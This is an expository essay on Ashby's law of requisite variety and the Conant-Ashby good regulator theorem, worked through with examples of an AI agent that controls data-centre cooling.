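# How much internal modelling an AI system needs to stay stable under disturbance

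## What a regulator does and what counts as a model

A regulator is the part of a system that acts to keep chosen quantities within bounds despite outside disturbances. Thermostats, autopilots and the reflexes that keep an animal's blood temperature steady are all regulators. Two fields study regulators. Cybernetics emerged in the 1940s as a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Control theory is the branch of engineering that designs controllers. Since the 1950s, researchers in both fields have tried to prove how much information or internal modelling a regulator needs to work. Their results are now relevant to AI systems that regulate something, and to the people and programs that oversee AI systems.

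*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports on AI agents that run the cooling of a data centre. They learn by reinforcement (trial and error with a numerical reward) inside a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a real facility. An agent sets the temperature of the chilled water, the temperature of the air from the cooling units, and the speed of the units' fans. Its designers want it to use as little energy as possible, but the service agreement requires the air at the servers' inlets to stay between 18 and 27 °C, with relative humidity between 30 and 60%. Meanwhile, the computing load and the outdoor temperature rise and fall.

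Here the agent is the regulator. The regulated system, which control engineers call the plant, is the air, water, pumps and server racks that the agent acts on. A disturbance is any influence from outside the regulator that would push the chosen quantities out of bounds, such as a burst of computing work or a hot afternoon. Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook mainly for biologists. Ashby's essential variables are the quantities that must stay within limits for the organism to live or the plant to run. For the cooling agent they are inlet temperature and humidity. The goal set contains the acceptable states of those variables, which here means every pairing of a temperature from 18 to 27 °C with a humidity from 30 to 60%.

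Real data centres can leave the goal set. In May 2026, Amazon Web Services had to shut down an overheating data centre in northern Virginia, and the crypto exchange Coinbase lost its core trading services for an extended period, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*.

Someone has to draw these lines before analysis can start. If a pump fails, one engineer may treat the failure as a change in the regulated system and another as one more disturbance. Ashby recommended treating it as a disturbance, because that groups together everything the regulator must counter. He also assumed throughout that outside considerations had already fixed the goal set. For the cooling agent, a contract fixes it. An AI system with open-ended tasks may have no equivalent contract, and much of the later theory depends on that gap.

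### Counting disturbances in bits

Variety is the number of distinguishable states that something can take, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. If the load on the cooling agent's hall has eight levels, its variety is 8, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify the level. If there are also four kinds of weather, which vary independently of the load, the combined variety is 8 × 4 = 32, or 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

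Variety depends on how finely the observer can distinguish states. Ashby's example was a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. It can make 64 signals, but an observer too far away to tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36. Similarly, a power meter with 1,024 steps would give the load a variety of 10 bits, while a cruder meter would give the same load 3. The number of bits a regulator needs therefore depends on the resolution chosen. For the cooling agent, a sensible choice is the coarsest resolution that still separates loads that need different cooling.

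Variety ignores how often each state occurs. Entropy takes this into account: it is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of state x. With eight equally likely loads the entropy is 3 bits, the same as the variety. If the hall spends half its hours at one level and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, the variety is still 3 bits but the entropy falls to about 2.4.

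Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is given by I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Suppose a sensor reports only whether the load is in the upper or lower four of its eight levels. If it makes no errors, it supplies 1 of the 3 bits. If one reading in a hundred is wrong, it supplies 0.919 bits, a figure that Ashby worked out from an example by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A 1% error rate therefore destroys about 8% of the information. The error rate is a poor guide to the information lost, since a coin toss in place of the sensor would be right half the time but supply no information.

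With these measures one can say exactly what good regulation looks like from outside. Ashby imagined a buyer who tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no clue about when the heat or the cold arrived. By the same test, a good cooling agent brings the mutual information between the weather and the inlet temperature close to zero, even though its fan speeds may follow the weather closely. (Thick insulation also lowers that figure, with no sensing whatever. Ashby compared such passive defences to a tortoise's shell, and the active kind to a fencer who must watch the opponent in order to parry.)

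Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, listed three ways to score the result: whether every outcome falls in the goal set, whether the root-mean-square of the outcomes on a numerical scale is small enough, and whether their entropy is small enough. They chose entropy, partly because it also works for outcomes that can be classified but not measured. Its weakness as a definition of success is that it rewards only constancy. Inlet air that stays at exactly 35 °C all year has zero entropy, even though it is 8 degrees too hot. Engineers who test cooling agents tend to use a criterion closer to the goal set. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, scores the share of time that groups of server blades spend between 20 and 40 °C, so a controller that sometimes fails still gets partial credit.

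### Sensing the error and sensing the cause

An error-controlled regulator senses only deviations that have already occurred. A thermostat in the server hall, for example, switches the cooling on when the air temperature rises above an upper threshold and off when it falls below a lower one. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) uses this kind of deadband control to simulate the cooling of an AI data centre. Because the thermostat receives no signal that a large computing job is about to start, it responds only after the air has warmed.

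A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance itself. A controller that reads the weather forecast and chills extra water before the afternoon heat arrives comes close, but it responds to a prediction of the disturbance, which can be wrong. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes using forecasts of hot periods to schedule evaporative cooling or set aside battery capacity in advance, with safety margins to allow for forecast errors. A meter on the servers' power supply gives a shorter but more dependable warning, because the electricity the servers draw turns into heat.

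Conant and Ashby gave the example of a cow, whose brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when its blood cools. This is error control, because the response begins only after the blood has cooled. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby concluded that error control is a primitive and inferior method that animals keep in reserve.

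Ashby had given the reason in 1956. An error-controlled regulator gets its information about the disturbance through the variable it is meant to hold steady. The steadier it holds that variable, the less information it gets, and if the variable never moved, it would get none. The regulator can therefore only partly succeed. Ashby also pointed out that this is often good enough in practice, because most essential variables have no sharp line between safe and fatal values. Small errors supply the information needed to prevent large ones. For example, the inlet air can drift from 22 to 24 °C and trigger a correction that keeps it well below 27 °C.

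How much the limit matters depends on timing. In Ashby's formal version, the regulator makes one response to each disturbance, after the outcome has appeared. A heat load that lasts for hours is easier to correct for, because the controller has time to bring the temperature fully back to its target.

The industry still uses error control. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes PID control as the standard for data-centre cooling, but criticises it as purely reactive. A PID controller computes its response from the present deviation, the running total of past deviations and the rate of change. The paper also identifies a weakness in the main alternative, model predictive control, which uses a physics-based model to plan cooling actions some way ahead. When the operator is cutting back the cooling, a small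 prediction error can be enough to breach the service agreement. Error control also has a strength that the cow example does not show. A thermometer at the inlet registers the effect of any disturbance that matters, including one missing from every forecast, such as a stuck valve. A controller that monitors only a fixed list of causes cannot respond to others, so it makes sense for a cooling agent to monitor both the known causes and the error.

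### Four things called a model

Describing cause control as control "with a model", as people often do, explains little because "model" can mean so many things. Readers usually cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem for the claim that every good regulator is a model. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly a model. A relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights still seems to be one, and so perhaps does a subway map on which only the connections are right. Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary between models and non-models in such examples, and admitted that one could make almost any assertion about models true by adjusting the definition. Four definitions matter for the results on regulators, and different theorems concern different ones.

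- A state-map model, Conant and Ashby's own choice, is a mapping from states of the regulated system to states of the regulator. The cooling agent has one if each combination of rack temperatures and airflow in the hall goes with one definite setting of the water, air and fans.
- A disturbance model consists of dynamics inside the controller that reproduce those of the disturbance. The cooling agent has one if some internal signal rises and falls on a 24-hour cycle, as the outdoor temperature does.
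- An attributed model is a set of beliefs about the environment that an observer can consistently assign to a regulator's internal states. The cooling agent has one if an engineer can read a number in its memory as "the load will probably rise in the next hour", and the number changes with new readings as such a belief should.
- A world model is an approximation of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state of the environment to the next. The cooling agent has one if it contains, in some usable form, the chance that faster fans will bring the inlet air from 26 to 25 °C within five minutes.

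A regulator can map states to responses without modelling what other responses would do. For example, an eight-row table can list a fan speed for each level of load, but nobody could work out from the table alone what would happen at some other fan speed. A regulator can also model a disturbance without modelling the equipment it controls. An internal 24-hour cycle may match the weather perfectly and contain nothing about pumps.

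The engineers' labels do not match the four senses either. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management* calls reinforcement learning a "model-free" alternative to predictive control, meaning that the learning method does not rely on an explicit model of the plant to choose actions. The trained network might still contain a model in any of the four senses. The agents in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* learned in a digital twin, a simulator with an elaborate model of the data centre. Whether the agents absorbed any part of that model is an empirical question.

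### Responses, distinctions and computation

The question "How much must a regulator have inside it?" also combines three separate quantities: how many responses the regulator has, how many distinctions it senses, and how much computation links the two.

Suppose each of the cooling agent's three controls has four positions. The agent then has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 responses, or 6 bits. If its only input is a sensor that reads "hot" or "not hot", it senses 1 bit, and a fixed rule based only on the current reading can use at most two of the 64 responses. An agent with a thousand thermometers and a single on-off switch has the opposite shortage. Ashby distinguished the two, giving the examples of a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen for poor sensing and a stuck rudder for poor action. The Virginia shutdown seems to have been a shortage of ways to act. Amazon's engineers could tell that the hall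 was hot, and the company's updates, as Futurism reported them, were about bringing more cooling capacity online.

How much a regulator must compute is a separate question from how much it senses and how many responses it has. In a hall with a hundred racks, each rack might have a thermometer that switches its own fan on or off. Taken as one regulator, the hundred thermometers and fans have 100 bits of sensing and 100 bits of response, but they need no computation beyond a wire from each thermometer to its fan. Another controller might read the heat output of several hundred queued jobs and decide only whether to open a second hall, which is 1 bit of response. The right decision depends on whether the jobs fit into the first hall's racks without overloading any of them, and no known method solves every such packing problem quickly when the number of jobs is large.

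A regulator without memory or randomness cannot use more different responses than it receives different readings. Apart from this constraint, a bound on one of the three quantities does not bound the others. Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956) bounds the variety of responses. If the law implies that the cooling agent needs 32 responses, one for each combination of load and weather, the agent could still choose the right one using either a 32-row table or a full simulation of the airflow.

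## 1956: the law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on the number of responses a regulator needs. Ashby derived it from a game between two players, D (the source of disturbances) and R (the regulator), who can both see a table of outcomes. D picks a row, and R sees that row and then picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column cross, and R wins if it is the one R wanted.

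R's chances depend on the table. Ashby's first example has three rows and three columns, and each row contains the outcomes a, b and c once, so R can get any chosen outcome whatever D does. In his next table, which has five rows and four columns, R can always get a or always get d, can get b only against some of D's moves, and can never get c. Little is true of every possible table, so Ashby considered only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If R stays in one column of such a table, every change in D's move changes the outcome, so R has to respond to D to control the outcome.

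### The counting bound

Under this restriction, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To prove this, suppose there are N disturbances (rows) and M responses (columns), and take any strategy for R, meaning a rule that assigns one column to each row. An outcome appears at most once in each column, so at most M rows can lead to it. Since each of the N rows leads to an outcome, at least N/M different outcomes occur across all of D's moves.

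For example, suppose the disturbance d is a whole number from 0 to 5, the response r is 0, 2 or 4, and the outcome is the remainder after dividing d + r by 6.

| Disturbance | r = 0 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| d = 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| d = 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| d = 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| d = 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| d = 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

No column repeats an outcome, so R cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 6/3 = 2. R can reach that limit by playing 0 against disturbances 0 and 1, 4 against 2 and 3, and 2 against 4 and 5. The outcome is then always 0 or 1. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of log₂ 6 = 2.585 and the responses have log₂ 3 = 1.585. The difference, 1 bit, is the variety left in the outcome.

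The law is V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R), where V is variety in bits, D is the disturbance, R is the regulator's response and E is the outcome. Ashby summarized it as "variety can destroy variety". A regulator with one response leaves the outcomes as varied as the disturbances. With two responses it can at best halve the number of different outcomes, and with three it can at best cut that number to a third.

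A designer can use the same inequality to find the minimum number of responses to provide. Keeping the outcome inside a goal set of G states takes at least N/G responses. The cooling agent faces 32 combinations of load and weather. If its acceptable inlet conditions count as four distinguishable states, it needs at least eight responses, provided the no-repeat condition holds for its hall.

Having enough responses does not guarantee success. In the example above, R could never keep the outcome within {0, 2}, although this set also has two members, because adding an even number to an odd disturbance always gives an odd outcome. If the three responses were 0, 1 and 3, the bound would still be two outcomes, but the best play would leave three. Ashby himself illustrated the bound with a table of nine disturbances and three responses, for which the bound is three outcomes, but the entries he chose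 allow no fewer than five. His proof still holds, because it concerns only the least variety possible with the most favourable entries. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) likewise treats the law as only a necessary condition, because a system may be able to respond differently to every condition and still respond inappropriately.

### The entropy form

Ashby proved a second version using entropies, which accounts for how often each disturbance occurs and also covers an endless sequence of disturbances. The no-repeat condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that once we know the response R, we are at least as uncertain about the outcome E as about the disturbance D. The derivation has four steps.

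1. The joint entropy of D and R splits in two ways: H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. By the no-repeat condition, H(E|R) is at least as large as H(D|R), so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. The right-hand side equals the joint entropy H(R,E), which can never exceed H(R) + H(E).
4. Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), which rearranges to

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

(Readers who check this against the 1999 electronic edition of the book will find H(E|D) in the last line where the derivation requires H(R|D).)

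If R always responds to a given disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero and the bound becomes H(D) − H(R). *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) restates the law in this form. With six equally likely disturbances, the example's best strategy uses each response a third of the time, so the bound is again 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit. The two outcomes are equally frequent, so their entropy equals the bound. If disturbance 0 instead occurs half the time and the other five share the rest equally, H(D) falls to 2.16 bits, and the same strategy gives an outcome entropy of 0.88 bits.

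Now suppose R picks its response by rolling a die. H(R|D) then equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Since H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between disturbance and response, the law can also take the form

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

So varied responses help only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance. A bound from 2000 on how much sensing can improve control also uses mutual information.

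*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), a paper on life extension, describes the H(R|D) term as the lack of "requisite knowledge", meaning knowledge of which action suits which disturbance. This name is misleading because H(R|D) measures how inconsistently R responds to each disturbance, and R can be consistently wrong. Suppose R confuses two of its responses, and plays 2 against disturbances 2 and 3, and 4 against disturbances 4 and 5. It still responds consistently to each disturbance, so H(R|D) remains zero, and it uses all three responses equally often, as before. But the outcomes are now 0, 1, 4, 5, 2 and 3, which is no regulation at all.

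### Disturbance that the system absorbs

Often part of a disturbance never reaches the essential variables, even if the regulator does nothing. Ashby allowed for this with an extra term. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, then up to k × M rows can lead to it, and the bound falls to V(E) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R). In the entropy version, a constant K takes the place of log₂ k:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − H(R),

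for a regulator that always answers the same disturbance in the same way. Ashby described tree bark and a seal's blubber as a "simple passive block". Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls K buffering, which is now the more familiar word.

If insulation makes disturbance 1 act exactly like 0, 3 like 2, and 5 like 4, every outcome now appears twice in its column, so K is 1 bit. R can then hold the outcome at 0 with the same three responses as before, because one bit of insulation has replaced one bit of response. For the cooling agent, a large tank of chilled water might do the same by making short bursts of computing work have the same effect as a steady load.

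### A response that is always safe

The proof depends above all on the no-repeat condition. If the example had a fourth column with 0 in every row, R could pick that column every time without looking at D's move, and the outcome would always be 0, however many rows there were. R would regulate perfectly with one response and no sensing, so the lower bound on responses would no longer hold.

This is consistent with the law, because the new column violates its main condition as fully as possible. In the version with buffering, k equals the number of rows, so log₂ k equals V(D) and the bound is zero or negative. Ashby excluded such tables from the start because they made R's game "too easy to be of interest".

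Engineers are very interested in easy games, though. A circuit breaker cuts the current in the same way whether the cause is a damaged cable or too many appliances. Switching off the servers in an overheating hall stops most of the heat, whether it came from a burst of work or a failed pump, but it also stops the computing. If the essential variables include service availability as well as temperature, switching off is no longer acceptable, and the regulator again needs a range of responses. The number of responses needed therefore depends heavily on the goal set, which Ashby required to be defined before any analysis began.

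Partial repeats are more common. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks are enough for the three possible guests, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B.

*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* deals with this by defining the environment as the set of states that require distinct behaviours. On that definition, the butler faces two environmental states instead of three, and a system with a universally safe response faces only one. The bound then always holds, but calculating it requires already knowing which disturbances need different responses, and finding that out may be most of the work of designing the regulator. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) also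 identifies how disturbances are counted as the key assumption, on which the law's validity in real applications depends.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a "limited tautology" and warned that treating it as an empirical truth could cause designers to miss options. Ashby would probably have accepted much of the first point. He wrote that the law does not depend on experiment, and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. The warning about design is more damaging, because an engineer who begins by matching disturbances with responses may never look for the insulation or cut-off switch that would make most of those responses unnecessary.

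### What R can see

The game also assumes that R sees D's move exactly. If a sensor in the six-disturbance example reports only whether d is below 3, R can use at most two of its responses. The bound then rises from two outcomes to three, and the best R can actually do is four. A sensor helps only if it separates disturbances that need different responses. One that reports whether d is odd or even also supplies 1 bit, but it doesn't reduce the number of outcomes, because R has to give the same response to disturbances 0, 2 and 4, which leaves three different outcomes, and the odd disturbances leave three others.

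R also needs a complete list of rows. Ashby showed that most complications can fit in the table as further components of the disturbance. A cyclist's disturbance, for instance, combines traffic and gusts. Noise inside the regulated system and an unknown starting state can also go into D. Ashby added that relabelling noise does not remove it, and that the regulator needs a new and more complex strategy.

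These components multiply, so if the six disturbances can combine with four starting states and three levels of noise, the table has 72 rows. With three responses and no repeats, the bound rises from 2 outcomes to 24. A disturbance that nobody thought of has no row, so a regulator that satisfies the law for every disturbance in the table may have no suitable response to it.

### Outcomes that matter more than others

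The proof counts outcomes regardless of how good or bad they are, so low variety does not show that regulation has succeeded. Inlet air stuck at 35 °C has zero entropy, for example, but is too hot. The law is still useful when only some outcomes are safe, because it shows how many responses are necessary to keep outcomes within the safe set.

The law also doesn't account for the size of disturbances and responses. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) calls this a key limitation and argues that larger-scale changes in the environment require larger-scale responses. It gives the example of the body, which resists infection with physical barriers such as the skin, general responses such as clotting and inflammation, and immune responses that identify particular pathogens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly extends the law to cover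 size, so a heater too weak for a blizzard counts as lacking variety.

The original table can represent the weak heater without extension, since the row for the blizzard contains no acceptable temperature. But counting columns would not reveal the problem, because a heater with 1,024 settings has 10 bits of variety even if its highest setting is far too low.

### One round or many

In the basic game, D moves once, R responds once, and the response takes effect before the outcome occurs. Ashby compared this to a mouse that sees the cat coming and reaches its hole before the cat strikes. Many regulators can instead act repeatedly against a lasting disturbance, which lets them manage with fewer distinct responses.

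Suppose R can add only 0 or 1. In one round, six disturbances and two responses leave at least three outcomes. But if the disturbance persists and R can act five times, its additions can sum to any number from 0 to 5, so it can bring every disturbance to 0. The law still holds if each sequence of five moves counts as a single response. Similarly, an on-off switch that a controller can set once a minute has 1 bit of variety at any moment but 60 bits over an hour. When disturbances keep arriving, the relevant comparison is therefore between rates, in bits per second or per hour.

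Ashby expressed this in terms of communication, stating that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel. In one of his exercises, a ship's telegraph from the bridge to the engine room can signal one of nine speeds at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions each second. Together they carry about 0.6 + 5.6 = 6.3 bits per second. Since experience shows that this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, Ashby asked readers to estimate an upper limit on the disturbances that threaten it, such as gusts, traffic and shoals. The answer of roughly 6.3 bits per second covers only the disturbances that need a response from the bridge, not the many others that a heavy hull absorbs.

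Ashby also applied the law to politics. People commonly said that Hitler had total control over Germany, but according to Ashby the law limited Hitler's power of regulation to "1 man-power". He admitted that only the future could test this. The claim seems hard to test, because man-power is not measured in bits and Ashby did not say which disturbances Hitler was supposed to be countering.

The comparison with communication corresponds precisely to Shannon's Theorem 10, which concerns a noisy channel with a second channel that carries corrections. *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, states that a correction channel with at least as much capacity as the noise can, with suitable encoding, remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, while one with less capacity cannot. Ashby translates noise as disturbance and the correction channel as the regulator.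 The message has zero entropy because the goal is to "transmit" a constant.

Only the negative half of Shannon's theorem carries over in full to Ashby's law, although Principia Cybernetica Web calls the two results isomorphic. Shannon's engineers can choose a code good enough to make the capacity sufficient, whereas Ashby's regulator is limited to the given table. In the six-disturbance example, the regulator does worse with responses 0, 1 and 3 than with 0, 2 and 4, even though its capacity is the same.

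### Why error control cannot be perfect

An error-controlled regulator does not see D's move, so its response can depend only on the outcome. Ashby claimed that under this rule, R can achieve no regulation at all in the basic game if no column contains repeats. He left out the formal proof, but it is short. Suppose that two different disturbances led to the same outcome. R's response would then be the same in both cases, so the same outcome would appear in two rows of one column, which the no-repeat condition forbids. Every disturbance must therefore lead to a different outcome.

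The entropy version gives the same result. Steps 2 and 3 of the derivation showed that H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R,E). If the outcome fixes the response, H(R,E) equals H(E), so H(E) is at least H(D).

These proofs formalize Ashby's argument that when a regulator senses disturbances through their effects, it gets less information the better it suppresses those effects. People who live at high altitude, for example, develop extra red blood cells only because their tissues have already run short of oxygen.

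The proof gives the regulator no memory, which makes it stricter than most practical situations. Suppose R begins with response 0 in the six-disturbance example. The first outcome then equals d, which identifies the disturbance. If the disturbance lasts, R can switch to the right response and keep the outcome at 0 or 1 for as long as it stores the first reading. Without memory, R could not do this, because an outcome of 0 could result from disturbance 0, which needs response 0, or disturbance 2, which needs response 4. Even with memory, R cannot change the first outcome. In a PID controller, the running total of past deviations provides this kind of memory, so the controller can maintain a correction after the deviation has gone.

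A regulator can also find the right response by trial and error. Ashby called this "hunt and stick", in which a machine moves at random from state to state until it reaches one where it stays. Suppose the goal set is {0, 1} and the disturbance lasts. For every disturbance, exactly one of the three responses gives an acceptable outcome, so a regulator that tries responses at random and keeps the first that works needs three tries on average. It never has to identify the disturbance, because it only needs to test whether the present outcome is acceptable and, if so, stay where it is. Ashby conceded that such a regulator looks fumbling beside an ordinary industrial one.

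### Responses without a model

A regulator could reach the bound in the six-disturbance example in at least three ways. It could look up the response in a six-row table. It could round the disturbance down to an even number and calculate which response brings the sum to 0 or 6. Or, if the disturbance lasts, it could try responses until one works. All three methods end with the same responses and the same 1 bit of variety in the outcome, although their internal workings have little in common. The law of requisite variety therefore bounds the responses a regulator needs but does not yet imply anything about an internal model.

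The entropy form requires the responses to carry information about the disturbances, at least 1.585 bits to limit the outcome to 1 bit of entropy. But a few wires from a sensor to a set of switches can carry that much. The law also does not require R to respond to the same disturbance the same way each time. In Ashby's table of nine disturbances, all three responses to the fourth disturbance give the outcome b, so R can choose among them at random without making the outcomes more varied.

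In 1970, Conant and Ashby wrote that people who modelled systems such as air traffic or the hormones of pregnant sheep still did so mostly because they believed a model might help, and that nobody had shown they needed one.

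## 1970: the good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby set out to supply the missing proof that a regulator must model the system it regulates. With that proof, the designer of an airport's traffic control could start by building a model without worrying that the work might be wasted. Neurophysiologists would know in advance that the brain models its surroundings, and could start investigating how. In their abstract, they claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic" with the system it regulates. Their title extended this claim to every good regulator. In AI, people usually take the theorem as a strong argument that model-based techniques are necessary, according to *good regulator theorem* (2021), a short note on its relevance to reinforcement learning. The theorem is correct, but it supports a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

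### States, responses and outcomes

The theorem involves three sets. S contains the states of the regulated system, R contains the regulator's responses, and Z contains the outcomes. In Conant and Ashby's example of a hunter firing at a pheasant, S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z includes both hits and misses.

Each state s has a fixed probability p(s). A regulator is a rule p(r|s), which gives the probability of each response r in each state s. The state and the response together determine the outcome, z = ψ(r, s). The probability of an outcome is therefore the sum of p(s) × p(r|s) over all the pairs (r, s) that lead to it. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy H(Z) as low as the table of outcomes allows. Unlike the law of requisite variety, the theorem places no restriction on the table, so an outcome can appear in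 a column any number of times.

Suppose the cooling agent can run its fans slow or fast, and the hall has four equally likely states. The entries are inlet temperatures.

| State of the hall | Slow fans | Fast fans |
|---|---|---|
| Light load, cool weather | 22 °C | 20 °C |
| Light load, warm weather | 22 °C | 21 °C |
| Heavy load | 29 °C | 22 °C |
| Servers off | 22 °C | 22 °C |

The agent can reach zero entropy by keeping the air at 22 °C in every state. To do this, it must run the fans slowly under both light loads and fast under the heavy load. When the servers are off, either speed works. An agent that always runs the fans slowly gets 22 °C three quarters of the time and 29 °C the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits.

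### Why randomizing gains nothing

Suppose the agent plays perfectly except under a light load in cool weather, when it chooses between slow and fast at random with equal probability. Overall, the air is at 22 °C seven eighths of the time and at 20 °C one eighth of the time, so the entropy is 0.54 bits. If the agent chooses slow more often, 22 °C becomes more common and the entropy falls, and it keeps falling until the agent always chooses slow.

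The proof generalizes this observation:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes plays r₁ and sometimes r₂ in the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Let z₁ be the outcome that is more likely overall, or either one if they are equally likely.
2. Let the regulator play r₁ slightly more often in that state and r₂ slightly less often, so that a small probability δ moves from z₂ to z₁.
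3. As δ grows, the entropy changes at the rate log₂[(p(z₂) − δ) / (p(z₁) + δ)]. The numerator is smaller than the denominator, so the rate is negative and the entropy falls.
4. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, which is a contradiction. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome.
5. The regulator can then keep any one of those responses for each state and drop the others, without changing the probability of any outcome. The result is still optimal, and it assigns exactly one response to each state.

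Such an assignment is a function h from S to R. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator the simplest optimal regulator because it contains no randomness. They counted it as a model of the system in the sense that h maps each state of the system to the regulator's response.

The example has 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign a fan speed to each of the four states. Two are optimal, and they differ only in the speed for an empty hall. Conant and Ashby pointed out that this is of some practical help, because a designer can search a finite number of functions and ignore the infinitely many rules that involve chance.

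To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby assumed that every optimal regulator produces the same probabilities of outcomes. This assumption is false in the game with six disturbances and the responses 0, 2 and 4. If the disturbances are equally likely, R can hold the outcome to 0 or 1, or else to 0 or 3, and the entropy is 1 bit either way. The theorem still holds because the proof involves altering a single regulator, without comparing two. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post that extends the result, also finds the assumption unnecessary.

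The assumption of fixed probabilities matters much more. Conant and Ashby described the regulated system as the regulator's opponent, but fixed probabilities mean that it cannot react to what the regulator does. The theorem therefore does not apply when, for example, a burglar can study a night guard's rounds and the guard does better to vary them at random.

The best function can also change with the probabilities. Suppose the fans can bring a lightly loaded hall to either 22 or 24 °C, while a second state always ends at 22 °C and a third always at 24 °C. The light load occurs 20% of the time, the second state 50% and the third 30%. Under the light load, the agent should choose 22 °C, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits, because 24 °C would give 1 bit. If the second and third states swap probabilities, it should choose 24 °C. Conant and Ashby accepted this consequence and wrote that a regulated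 system whose statistics drift slowly needs a model that changes with them. A state with zero probability adds nothing to the entropy, so an optimal regulator can respond to it in any way. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about a disturbance that the designer considered impossible.

### Which regulators the theorem covers

The title refers to every good regulator, but the proof covers only the simplest optimal ones. An agent that sets the fan speed in an empty hall by tossing a coin is as successful as any other, yet its responses are not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that optimal regulators which are not models exist, but called them "unnecessarily complex".

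Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the 1970 paper does not strictly prove its title even on its own terms, and they prove a theorem of their own about attributed models. They credit two earlier blog posts with noticing the gap. In the first, from 2016, the mathematician John Baez reported getting stuck on the paper, which he thought used basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly stated its hypotheses or its conclusion. He wrote down his own guess at the core of the theorem. In the second, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had ever seen in mathematics.

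The theorem also does not cover regulators that are nearly optimal. Suppose the cooling agent picks the wrong speed for one in every hundred heavy loads and is otherwise perfect. The entropy is about 0.03 bits, and most engineers would call this a good regulator. But its response to a heavy load is partly random, so h does not exist and the proof does not apply. Since every real regulator makes some mistakes, this restriction may matter more in practice than the one about simplicity.

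### How little the function has to contain

"Isomorphism" usually means a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, but the proof yields only a function, which can merge states. In the cooling example, h sends both light loads to slow fans, so an engineer who sees the fans running slow cannot tell what the weather is. Conant and Ashby listed several definitions of isomorphism and chose one that requires only that the regulator's actions be the system's actions "seen through a mapping", and that mapping may discard almost everything.

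If heavy loads never occurred, slow fans would be optimal in every remaining state, and h could be a constant that discards all information about the state. A regulator that always does the same thing would then count as a model of the hall. At the opposite extreme, Wentworth described a regulator that receives the state of a complicated system and passes it on as its response. This also counts as a model, although the regulator has done no modelling.

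*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimizes entropy must have a deterministic policy, which the paper does not count as meaningful evidence of a model. This slightly overstates the theorem, because the agent that tosses a coin in the empty hall also minimizes entropy, although its policy is random. The paper's main point is still right, because knowing that the cooling agent always responds to a heavy load in the same way does not tell us whether it contains anything that could predict a temperature.

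The function also leaves out what other responses would have done. In a second hall, slow fans under a heavy load might give 24 °C instead of 29 °C, yet the optimal rules would be the same for both halls. If the fast setting broke, the first hall would overheat under a heavy load and the second would not, but an agent that contained only h could not predict this difference.

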